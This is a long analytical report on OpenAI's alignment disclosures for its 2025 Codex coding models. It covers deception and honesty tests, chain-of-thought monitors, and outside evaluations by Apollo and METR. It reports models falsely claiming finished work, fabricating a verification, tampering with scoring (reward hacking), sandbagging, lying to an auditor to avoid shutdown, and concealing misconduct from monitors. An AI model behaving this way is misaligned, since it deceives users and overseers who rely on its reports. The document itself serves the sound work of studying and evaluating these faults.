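# What OpenAI disclosed about the alignment of its 2025 Codex models

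## The three Codex models, their parents and their safety documents

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a language model that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands until it has finished the user's task. OpenAI launched it on 16 May 2025 with a model called codex-1, then released GPT-5-Codex in September and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI developed each model from one of its general reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. It published a safety document with each Codex model.

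Much of the testing in those documents concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its users and its developer intend. A coding agent has more ways to fall short than a chatbot. It can claim to have finished work it never did, delete a user's edits, write malware on request, or obey a prompt injection, which is an instruction an attacker has planted in material the model reads. OpenAI tested all four behaviours in 2025 but never published scores on all four for any one model.

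| Model | Release | Descent, as OpenAI describes it | Safety document | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 | 16 May 2025 | a version of o3 | addendum | 8 pages |
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025 | a version of GPT-5 | addendum | 7 pages |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 (card dated 18 November) | built on "an update to our foundational reasoning model" | system card | 26 pages |

### What the extra training rewarded

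OpenAI turned general models into coding models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards behaviour that earns reward. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), which covers codex-1, the model practised on real coding tasks in a variety of environments. OpenAI wanted it to produce code like that which human developers write and accept in a pull request (a proposed change that colleagues review before adding it to the codebase), follow instructions closely, and run the project's tests repeatedly until they pass. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes the training of GPT-5-Codex in almost the same words.

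OpenAI stated these aims but did not publish how it turned a preference about style into a numerical reward, or how it weighed a passing test against a neglected instruction. The weighting matters because a test suite checks only what its writers thought to check, so rewarding a model for passing it can also reward code that merely satisfies the tests. The documents are more specific about two safety measures. OpenAI penalized codex-1 when its reports did not match its actions, and rewarded GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for leaving a user's edits in place.

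The range of practice tasks widened over the year. For GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) lists building whole projects from scratch, adding features and tests, debugging, large restructurings of existing code, and code review. For the November model, the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) mentions pull requests, code review, work on user interfaces and answering questions. The card omits the earlier sentence about human style, instructions and passing tests. OpenAI may well have kept those aims, but the card does not confirm it.

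### The descent of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

OpenAI does not describe GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a version of GPT-5.1, although the name suggests that it is one. In the card, the company writes that the model is built on "an update to our foundational reasoning model", and that this update was trained on many-step tasks in software engineering, mathematics, research, medicine and computer use. The release post, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), uses nearly the same wording and also names no base model.

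Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max* notes that OpenAI had released a coding version of GPT-5.1, called GPT-5.1-Codex, the week before it announced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The new model then replaced GPT-5.1-Codex as the default in Codex. In December OpenAI went back to its older phrasing when its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2-Codex as a version of GPT-5.2.

The November card compares GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with gpt-5.1-thinking, the reasoning model of the GPT-5.1 series. Two of its tables label the comparison column "5.1r" without explanation, but the label almost certainly means gpt-5.1-thinking. The column shows 0.967 on a test of jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a refusal) and 0.936 on image prompts about self-harm, the same scores that OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports for gpt-5.1-thinking.

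So gpt-5.1-thinking is only loosely the parent of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When codex-1 and o3 differ on a test, the coding training is the likely cause. But when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and gpt-5.1-thinking differ, the cause could equally be the unnamed "update" that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was built on, and the card gives no way to tell which.

### Compaction

The November model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, is the first that OpenAI trained to work across multiple context windows, using a process called compaction. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI tested codex-1 with a window of at most 192,000 tokens. Long coding sessions exceed such limits because each file the agent opens and each command's output takes up room. As GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nears its limit, it prunes the session history, keeps what it treats as most important,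 and continues in a fresh window. It repeats this until the task is done, over millions of tokens if necessary. Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, could already compact conversations in September.

OpenAI reported longer runs with each new model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), a codex-1 task typically took between 1 and 30 minutes. In testing, OpenAI saw GPT-5-Codex work alone for more than seven hours, and by November it had seen GPT-5.1-Codex-Max work for more than 24 hours.

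In a day-long run, more can go wrong before anyone checks the result. Pruning might also discard an early request from the user, such as to leave one directory alone. This is conjecture, as the card contains no test of it. OpenAI says it let the model use up to ten context windows in its cybersecurity tests. It does not say how many it allowed in the tests of malware refusal, prompt injection and destructive actions, so those scores may describe the model only within a single window.

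### System cards and addenda

A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and safeguards at release. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on what such cards contain and who publishes them, sorts their contents into four categories, including the system's intended use, evaluation results and known weaknesses. It rates known weaknesses as perhaps the most useful category to an organisation considering the system. OpenAI says on its hub page, *Deployment safety*, that it aims to share how deployed models perform in evaluations, which risks it measures and what it does to improve.

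An addendum is a shorter system card for a variant of a model, and it relies on the parent model's card for whatever the developer did not test again. For codex-1, the parent's card is the 33-page o3 and o4-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025). It covers refusals, jailbreaks, false statements of fact, bias, and conflicts between instructions from different sources, and it summarises work by three outside evaluators on autonomy, deception and hacking.

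The eight-page codex-1 addendum repeats little of this and refers readers to the o3 card for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI argues that codex-1's capabilities should be much the same as o3's, because the extra training went into coding style and safety and the two models perform similarly on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. This argument seems reasonable for capabilities but is weaker for conduct, because more reinforcement learning could make a model more or less honest about its work without changing its coding scores.

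Most of the codex-1 addendum covers four risks of the product: harmful requests, prompt injection, coding mistakes, and false claims of finished work. OpenAI describes each risk, lists its countermeasures, and reports at least one score for every risk except coding mistakes. The rest contains refusal tests in ordinary conversation, a jailbreak test, and a short passage on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for judging whether a model has become dangerously capable in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement.

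The GPT-5-Codex addendum keeps the conversational tests and the sections on harmful requests and prompt injection, adds two pages on the sandbox, and drops the section on false claims. It also reports that the model improved significantly on hacking tests, but it doesn't include the results.

The 26-page GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card returns to full reporting on capabilities. Pages 9 to 26 deal almost entirely with the Preparedness Framework and outside evaluations. The card covers malware, prompt injection and a new test of destructive actions in about three pages, compared with about five for product risks in the codex-1 addendum, and it does not restore the earlier section on false claims.

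Whether OpenAI calls a document an addendum or a system card matters little. It titled the GPT-5.2-Codex document an addendum but called it "this system card" in the introduction. gpt-5.1-thinking has only a four-page addendum, which relies on the GPT-5 system card. GPT-5.1-Codex may have no document of its own, since a list of OpenAI's card titles in the web archive ConductAtlas has none for it between the GPT-5-Codex addendum and the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card. The Max card includes a few of GPT-5.1-Codex's scores.

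### The sandbox, from cloud container to laptop

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. The sandbox for codex-1 was strict, with each task running in its own container, a temporary virtual computer on OpenAI's servers that held the user's code. During setup, the container could go online to fetch the project and the software libraries it depends on. OpenAI cut the connection before the model took control. When the model finished, the user saw a log of its actions and a diff showing every changed line, and decided whether to keep the work.

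The codex-1 addendum lists the sandbox's lack of network access as a countermeasure to three of the four product risks. The fourth is false claims, which a sandbox cannot prevent.

The addendum also lists what could go wrong without the sandbox. With network access, the agent could mistakenly send a server so many requests that they resembled an attack, or destroy data in a remote database. On a user's own computer, it could accidentally destroy data in any directory it could write to, or misconfigure the machine.

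Both conditions soon arose. Codex CLI works on the user's own machine, and on launch day OpenAI made a version of o4-mini its default model. The addendum has no scores for that model, a smaller relative of codex-1. On 3 June, 18 days after the launch, OpenAI began to let users give Codex internet access during a task. It later said users had told it they understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves. An agent may need internet access if, for example, it finds halfway through a task that it needs a library the user forgot to install.

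With GPT-5-Codex, the main model could also work on users' computers. There, the operating system enforces the sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and seccomp and Landlock on Linux. By default, the agent has no network access and can edit files only in the current workspace, the project's folder. If a command fails within these limits, the user can approve running it outside the sandbox with full access. In September 2025, users could also set the agent to one of three modes. The most cautious was read-only, with explicit approvals. The middle mode gave the agent access to the whole workspace but required it to ask before going further. The most permissive let it read files anywhere and run commands with network access. OpenAI introduced an experimental sandbox for Windows with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and no longer called it experimental by GPT-5.2-Codex.

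The default protects whatever is outside the workspace, but not the developer's own unfinished work inside it. A careless deletion in the cloud container damages only a copy, but on a laptop it damages the original, which is the harm the codex-1 addendum had described.

OpenAI has since closed part of this gap. Its mid-2026 documentation, *Agent approvals & security*, describes a default in which the agent can no longer write to the project's .git folder, where the version-control program Git stores the project's saved history. This default does not protect edits that the developer has not yet saved to that history. Users can also have a second AI agent answer eligible approval requests. They can still turn off the sandbox and approvals together, with an option whose name begins with "dangerously". For cloud tasks, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an internet connection that is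 off by default. Users who turn it on can restrict it to named sites and to the types of web request that normally only fetch data.

### How to read a score

Nearly every safety result in the Codex documents is a share of test cases, rounded to two or three decimals. A score of 0.98 for refusing malware requests means the model refused 98% of the requests in the test. The metric not_unsafe is the share of answers in which a grader finds no content that OpenAI's policy forbids. Higher scores are better on both measures.

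OpenAI usually doesn't report how many cases a test contains. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card gives the number for several capability tests, including 350 virology questions, 108 questions on laboratory protocols and 30 machine-learning competitions, but not for the tests of malware, prompt injection or destructive actions.

In the o3 and o4-mini card, o4-mini scored 0.93 on refusing extremist propaganda and o3 scored 1. OpenAI explained in a footnote that the category had only 30 prompts and that o4-mini had refused 28 of them, so the gap came from two answers.

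A model that passes all 100 cases of a test could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. At that rate, if the cases are independent, it would pass all 100 with probability 0.97 to the power 100, or about 0.05, which is unlikely but not absurd. The general version is called the rule of three: after n cases without a failure, the true failure rate could, at the 95% confidence level, be as high as roughly 3 divided by n. That is 10% for 30 cases and 0.3% for 1,000. Rounding can also hide a few failures, since a model that failed four cases in 1,000 would still score 1 in a table with two decimals.

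Small changes between models are just as hard to interpret. A model with a true failure rate of 2% has about a 13% chance of passing all 100 cases in a test, so a rise from 0.98 to 1 on a test of that size could easily be luck, as could a small decline. When GPT-5-Codex scored slightly below gpt-5-thinking in some categories of forbidden content, OpenAI attributed the difference to "natural noise in the evaluation". That may be right, but outside readers cannot check it without knowing the number of cases.

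The scores also do not measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because the test cases are not a sample of what users ask. OpenAI built its harder refusal tests, the Production Benchmarks, around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI has not published how the mix of cases in the coding tests compares with real use, so those scores could overstate or understate how often the models fail in practice.

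## False claims of finished work

In early tests, OpenAI gave codex-1 software tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible, such as changing code that did not exist. The model often replied that it had finished. This is a serious fault in an agent that people leave to work alone, because they may rely on code that the agent never edited, built or deployed.

The fault probably came from o3, the model codex-1 was based on. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that o3 sometimes reported actions it had not taken and tasks it had not completed. It attributes such behaviour partly to reinforcement learning. A false answer that gets past an unreliable grader earns a high reward, so training can make false answers more likely even when the model's own reasoning shows doubt.

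As a simplified example, suppose a task is impossible and a grader accepts a false claim of success with probability q. If an accepted claim earns 1 point and an honest report of failure earns nothing, the false claim earns q points on average and scores higher whenever q is above zero. Now suppose the developer deducts c points for each false claim the grader catches and gives r points for an honest report. The false claim then earns q − (1 − q)c points on average, and the honest report scores higher if r is larger than that. If the grader misses 30% of false claims and the deduction is 1 point, a false claim averages −0.4 points. OpenAI added both a penalty and a reward for codex-1 but published none of these values.

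### Training codex-1 on impossible tasks

Training of this kind needs tasks the developer already knows to be impossible. OpenAI produced them by altering real coding environments and generating synthetic ones. In some tasks, the container lacked key files that the user's request depended on, or held a different repository (a project's stored code) from the one the request was about. Because OpenAI had created the obstacle, a grader would not have to work out whether a better programmer could have finished the job.

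During reinforcement learning, OpenAI penalized the model when its results did not match its actions, and rewarded it for correctly pointing out missing resources, limits of the environment and its own uncertainty. The model could have avoided the penalty by writing a report too vague to contradict its actions. The reward gave it a reason to state the problem openly.

OpenAI measured progress on synthetic cases with unexpected container or code states. The share of cases in which the agent correctly said it could not complete the task rose from 15% before the training to 85% afterwards. So large a rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since even in a test of 20 cases it would mean going from 3 correct statements to 17.

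It is less certain how far the improvement carries over to everyday work. The test cases resemble the training scenarios, and OpenAI does not say whether it kept the two sets separate. Many real failures are also less clear-cut than a missing repository. For example, an agent may falsely report that a feature is finished when it works for most inputs but breaks on one, and this test would not catch that.

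The test would also give a perfect score of 1 to a model that declared every task impossible, and OpenAI did not publish how often codex-1 gave up on tasks it could have done. Codex-1's SWE-bench results stayed close to o3's, which suggests that it did not start giving up far more often.

### Checking a claim against the terminal log

Even after training, codex-1 did not correctly admit failure in about one in seven of the impossible cases. In those cases, the user needs another way to find out what happened. OpenAI trained the model to cite its actions, with links to the files it changed and the terminal commands it ran.

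If codex-1 reports that all tests pass, for example, the user can follow the citation to the command's output in the log and check whether the tests ran and whether any failed. If the model claims to have repaired a function that never existed, the diff will show either no repair or a new function, and both results should make the user suspicious.

Citations make it easier to catch work that never happened than work that is wrong. A log can prove that a test passed, but the agent may have written that test itself. The user also has to check the citations, which takes little effort after a task of a few minutes but much more after a run of several hours.

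Neither later Codex document repeats the test of impossible tasks, although the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card briefly discusses falsified completion when describing an outside evaluator's work. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2-Codex in December, its summary of safety measures mentioned special training against harmful tasks and prompt injections, but not against false reports. OpenAI may have kept the codex-1 training in all these models, but without a score, outsiders cannot tell whether it still worked after each new round of coding training. The closest published evidence is about the parent models.

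### Deception tests for o3 and gpt-5-thinking

The GPT-5 card treats false completion as a form of deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions to the user. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking similarly to codex-1, giving it tasks that were partly or wholly infeasible and rewarding it for admitting it could not fully complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, some required tools that OpenAI had disabled, and some lacked information needed for the answer.

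OpenAI then compared the model with o3 on four tests:

| Test | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | deception rate (lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Web questions with broken browsing tools | deception rate (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| CharXiv questions with the images removed | deception rate (lower is better) | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| AbstentionBench | recall (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.53 |

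In the coding test, the obstacle might be a lack of network access, missing hardware or a task too large to finish. OpenAI sorted the obstacles into 11 types, and gpt-5-thinking was deceptive less often than o3 on 10 of them. In the browsing test, the question required a web search but the search tool did not work, so a confident answer had to rest on invented results. Another test used CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, with the charts removed. An honest model should report that the charts are missing, but o3 gave a deceptive response in 87% of cases.

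AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, contains questions that are ambiguous, badly posed or impossible to answer. Its recall score is the share of these questions that a model declines to answer, and gpt-5-thinking still answered nearly half of them.

The gains are uneven. The deception rate fell by about 90% on missing images and 82% on broken tools, but by only 64% on coding, which left coding with the highest rate of the three. Recall on AbstentionBench rose by just nine points, possibly because OpenAI had trained the model on broken tools, missing inputs and blocked coding tasks, whereas AbstentionBench is an external benchmark. If so, part of the improvement is specific to the kinds of situations the model was trained on. But AbstentionBench may also be harder, since the model gets an error message when a tool is broken but no such warning when a question is badly posed.

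OpenAI's published addendum on GPT-5-Codex includes none of these tests. The 0.17 figure therefore describes the model before OpenAI specialized it for coding, and GPT-5-Codex could have been more or less honest.

### How often deception occurred in ordinary conversations

Models are far more likely to make false claims on impossible tasks than in normal use. To estimate the everyday rate, OpenAI used a chain-of-thought monitor, an automated system that reads a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran the monitor on responses from o3 and a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

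OpenAI checked the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations. It estimated that 81% of the conversations the monitor flagged were deceptive (its precision) and that the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive ones (its recall). The false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out. Among 10,000 o3 responses, the monitor would flag 480, and about 389 of those would be deceptive. If those 389 are 84% of all the deceptive responses, the total is about 463, or 4.6%. The same calculation for gpt-5-thinking gives 2.0%.

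This correction holds only if the monitor is as precise on real conversations as it was on the internal set. Precision falls when deception is rarer, because false alarms then make up more of the flags. OpenAI did not publish the proportion of deceptive conversations in its internal set. If that proportion was higher than in real use, the true rates are probably below 4.6% and 2.0%.

The rates also combine serious and trivial cases, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for coding. OpenAI found gpt-5-thinking worse than o3 in only one category: omitting citations that the model's instructions required. In many of those cases, there was no relevant source to cite.

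### Why codex-1's 0.15 and gpt-5-thinking's 0.17 are not comparable

After training, codex-1 did not correctly admit failure in 15% of test cases, and gpt-5-thinking was deceptive in 17% of coding tasks. These rates come from different tests that measured different things, so their similarity doesn't show that the two models were about equally honest.

For codex-1, OpenAI counted correct statements that the agent could not complete the task. Any other outcome lowered the score, which could include a reply that broke off without explanation or gave the wrong reason for the failure. For gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI counted responses that a classifier judged deceptive, so a confused but sincere reply might not count. An agent that admitted it had not finished, but falsely claimed to have run the tests, might pass the codex-1 test but count as deceptive in the GPT-5 one.

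The obstacles also differed. For codex-1, they were unexpected states of the container or the code, such as missing files, which an agent can often discover with a single search. The GPT-5 test included tasks that were too large, which an agent may recognize only after a lot of work.

The scores of the less honest models support this reading. Before its honesty training, codex-1 did not admit failure in 85% of cases, while o3, its parent, had a deception rate of 47%. If the tests were interchangeable, these rates should be closer. The difference in tests is the simpler explanation, though the coding training might have made codex-1 less honest than o3.

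A change of definition alone can greatly alter the measured rate of deception. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test with an impossible coding task. The rate of covert actions was 57% at first, and 2.1% after Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, adopted a stricter definition of deception.

### GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

On 11 December 2025, about three weeks after the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI published deception rates for gpt-5.1-thinking, the model it had used for comparison in the Max card. They appear in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2:

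| Test (deception rate, lower is better) | gpt-5.1-thinking | gpt-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had elicited deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

Gpt-5.2-thinking was much less deceptive than the older model in real traffic but more deceptive on impossible coding tasks. OpenAI attributes part of the coding result to cases where the request did not match the codebase, in which the model tended to write the entire missing codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this "arguably benign" because the model was trying to do what the user wanted and did not simply claim success.

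That defence is partly convincing, because writing a program is different from lying about it. But OpenAI had included mismatched repositories in codex-1's training and rewarded the model for pointing out the problem. A developer who opened the wrong project by mistake would surely prefer a one-line warning to thousands of lines of new code. OpenAI does not report what the coding rate would be without these cases, so it is unclear how much of the rise they explain.

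In the missing-image tests, some prompts required a fixed format, such as "Only output an integer", which left no room to explain that the image was missing. gpt-5.2-thinking usually obeyed and made up an answer. Strict formats cannot fully explain this, because the rate of made-up answers also rose by 20 points when the format was lenient. Coding agents could face the same conflict between honesty and obedience, since OpenAI trains them to follow instructions closely and other programs often need their output in a fixed format.

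Comparing this table with the August figures for o3 and gpt-5-thinking takes more care than comparing figures within it. OpenAI describes the 1.6% rate in real traffic as slightly lower than GPT-5's, and both numbers come from monitors that read the chain of thought. But the December figures come from A/B tests before release, in which some users get the new model and others the old one, and OpenAI published no new precision or recall for the monitor.

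The newer model may also have been harder to monitor. In a section added to the GPT-5.2 card in April 2026, OpenAI reported that gpt-5.2-thinking's reasoning was somewhat less useful to monitors than gpt-5-thinking's. In tests of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), the monitor missed what appeared to be genuine cases. The difference between 2.1% and 1.6% is therefore too small to trust, but the fall from 7.7% to 1.6% is large enough that the model's behaviour probably did improve.

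The comparison is even weaker for the tests on impossible tasks. On coding, the rate was almost the same for gpt-5-thinking (17%) and gpt-5.1-thinking (17.6%), and OpenAI describes the two tests in similar terms. On missing images, however, the rate rose from 9% to about 34% between the same two models. In December, OpenAI counted any attempt to answer as a failure, which may be a harsher standard than the one it used in August. The December table doesn't include gpt-5-thinking, so it doesn't show whether the model or the test had changed.

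### Coding deception in the cards of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) has no separate section on deception. To measure deception, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. This gives a more realistic picture of ordinary use than earlier tests with impossible tasks, but OpenAI presents the deception rates only in a chart and uses them mainly to check that nothing had become much worse.

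By July, OpenAI had developed this method into what it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series, misrepresented completed work about 30% less than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI used a lenient threshold for statistical significance and did not correct for comparing many behaviours at once, so some of the changes it reports could be due to chance.

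In its own staff's coding sessions, however, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, although such cases remained rare. It also saw the model cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. In one session, the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not. When the user challenged it, the model found that its script had inserted the expected answer. The improvement in chat had evidently not eliminated the problem in long coding sessions, where OpenAI advises users to supervise the agent.

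The July card also reports that on impossible coding tasks and tasks with unreliable tools, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning often included a plan to be open about the failure, but its final reply could still present unverified work as complete. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss such replies, so a low flag rate from that monitor may partly reflect missed cases.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again included a dedicated test of coding deception. The test counts misleading statements in the model's final response, including false claims that it has completed actions, run checks or is still working in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times that of GPT-6 Astra. On a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was nearly eight times that of GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI gives these ratios in the text but shows the underlying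 rates only in charts. It chose tasks likely to provoke such behaviour and ran the tests without the standard instructions that discourage it in OpenAI's own products, so users should see lower rates.

Ratios like these depend heavily on the details of the test. In another test, the model had to answer a question that required a search tool it did not have, and OpenAI counted how often it failed to say so. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was at first ten times GPT-6 Astra's. In an appendix added later in September, after OpenAI had slightly updated its tests, it was almost 49 times as high, at 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra did far better in both versions, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

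For the September card, OpenAI also simulated how each model would have continued 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. A monitor flagged low-severity misconduct, which includes overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success, in 13.62% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Flags for deception and for concealed uncertainty were also less common for GPT-6 Astra.

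These tasks are much closer to what Codex users do than the synthetic cases of 2025, but the improvement may be smaller than it looks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded sessions where either model showed signs of this awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer of the more serious flags, so awareness does not seem to explain that difference. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misconduct in its chain of thought, which the monitor relies on to detect false reports.

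## What outside evaluators found in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the only one of the three Codex models whose safety document includes outside tests of deception and autonomy. Apollo Research tested it for deception. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, measured how demanding a task the model could complete alone. OpenAI summarises Apollo's work in two paragraphs and gives no rates. METR published its own report with detailed figures, so its findings are much easier to check.

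### Apollo's tests

Apollo tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for deception, in-context scheming and the ability to commit sabotage. A model schemes in context when its prompt gives it a goal and it covertly pursues that goal against the wishes of its users or developers. The sabotage tests measure how capable a model is of sabotage rather than how inclined it is to commit it. When Apollo ran them on o3, for example, the prompt told the model to sabotage another AI system.

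One of Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5 (called gpt-5-thinking in OpenAI's cards) shows how such an evaluation works. The model takes measurements and reports them to an auditor, and it has information that an honest report could lead regulators to shut its organisation down. With an ordinary statement of its goal, GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs. When told that nothing except the goal mattered, it did so in 21%, and it usually maintained the false report when the auditor asked again. The corresponding rates for o3 were 0% and 1%.

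Apollo also tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with compaction switched on, in every task configuration where at least one rollout had exceeded 100,000 tokens. Overall performance improved slightly, but in some settings it got worse. Deception rates did not change significantly with the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its context.

This is the card's only evidence on whether the model behaves differently in longer runs. The evidence is limited because OpenAI built compaction for tasks of millions of tokens but does not report how long Apollo's longest runs were.

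### Apollo's findings

According to OpenAI, Apollo found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about as able and inclined to scheme as other recent frontier models, including GPT-5. Like them, it sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished a task, broke rules or denied what it had done. Its rates of covert deception were broadly comparable to GPT-5's. Apollo concluded that the model probably could not cause catastrophic harm through scheming.

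In specific tasks, however, Apollo found elevated rates of falsified task completion and of strategic sandbagging, where the model underperformed to gain something. Apollo thought this might mean the model was more prone than GPT-5 to reward hacking, which is earning a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

For people who use a coding agent, these exceptions matter more than the overall comparison. OpenAI had trained codex-1 to avoid falsely claiming to have finished work, but an outside tester found more of these claims from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than from GPT-5 on some tasks. OpenAI does not report how many tasks showed the increase, what those tasks involved or how large the increase was.

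Reward hacking is a natural explanation for the false completions. It explains sandbagging less easily, because doing poorly normally lowers a model's score. But some tests give a model a reason to do poorly. In Apollo's tests, for instance, GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

OpenAI put all of this on the last page of the card, under the heading "Sandbagging". The heading comes from its Preparedness Framework, which lists sandbagging as an area that needs early research but does not yet qualify for full tracking. The contents page has no entry for deception, so a reader looking for evidence about honesty could easily miss it. As of June 2026, OpenAI had not added Apollo's rates to the web version of the card either.

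### METR's access and independence

METR assessed whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or models OpenAI might develop from it within six months, could make AI researchers more than ten times as fast or survive independently while evading shutdown. It judged both unlikely unless progress sped up sharply.

METR says it did not assess the model's alignment. It also did not assess the risk of sabotage inside AI companies, which it had assessed for GPT-5. OpenAI's summary mentions neither limit. METR did check for cheating and sandbagging, because either could distort its measurements. Most of the figures that outside evaluators have published on the model's behavior come from those checks.

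The work took two weeks. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November and got access to its written reasoning a day later. It received what turned out to be the final version on 7 November. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. The results in METR's report date from after that warning, except where METR mentions an early version. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, five days before the model's release.

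METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. According to METR, both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

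Some of METR's reasoning also depends on OpenAI's assurance that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR did not verify this independently. If the assurance were wrong, a chain of thought with no sign of misalignment would be much weaker evidence of good behaviour.

### The time horizon

METR measures a model's autonomy by its time horizon. It gives the model software tasks, most of which human contractors have already completed, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length means how long a person would work on the task, not how long the model runs.

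GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. GPT-5's was 2 hours 15 minutes according to OpenAI and 2 hours 17 minutes according to METR. The newer model's 95% confidence interval runs from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes and overlaps heavily with GPT-5's. But much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models in similar ways, so the comparison is more reliable than the overlap suggests. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were only about 30 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 26 minutes for GPT-5.

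METR got these results using its own scaffold. With the Codex scaffold, it estimated a horizon of less than an hour, possibly because OpenAI designed Codex for different kinds of work. METR could not run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks.

The improvement over GPT-5 was modest, so the model is less likely to have acquired a new ability to deceive its testers. But a model can become less honest without becoming more capable, and its time horizon would not reflect that change.

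### Reward hacking in METR's tests

METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for reward hacking. The monitor flagged 27 runs. METR's staff read these and confirmed reward hacking in 14, or 3.6% of all runs. The same monitor had caught 95% of the reward hacks in an earlier collection of known cases from other models, so it probably missed few here, unless the new model cheated in unfamiliar ways.

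METR counted the 14 runs as failures. If it had counted them as successes, the model's time horizon would have been about 3 hours 50 minutes. In its card, OpenAI mentions only METR's view that this treatment did not penalize the model unfairly. It does not report how often the model cheated.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini card reports a lower overall rate for o3. METR detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of all task attempts, but much more often on one task, in which o3 had to make code run faster. There, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

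The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the kind of task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a rate of 0.7% for an earlier version of o3 on HCAST, a broad set of software and reasoning tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests that access to the entire scoring code on RE-Bench may have both made cheating easier and prompted o3 to try it. The greater difficulty of the tasks could also have contributed.

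The difference between o3's 1% cheating rate and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 3.6% could come entirely from the mix of tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 385 runs included both HCAST and RE-Bench. o3 cheated in 0.7% of its HCAST runs and 30% of its RE-Bench runs. A model that cheated at those same rates would have an overall rate of about 3.6% if a tenth of its runs came from RE-Bench, but about 1% if a hundredth did.

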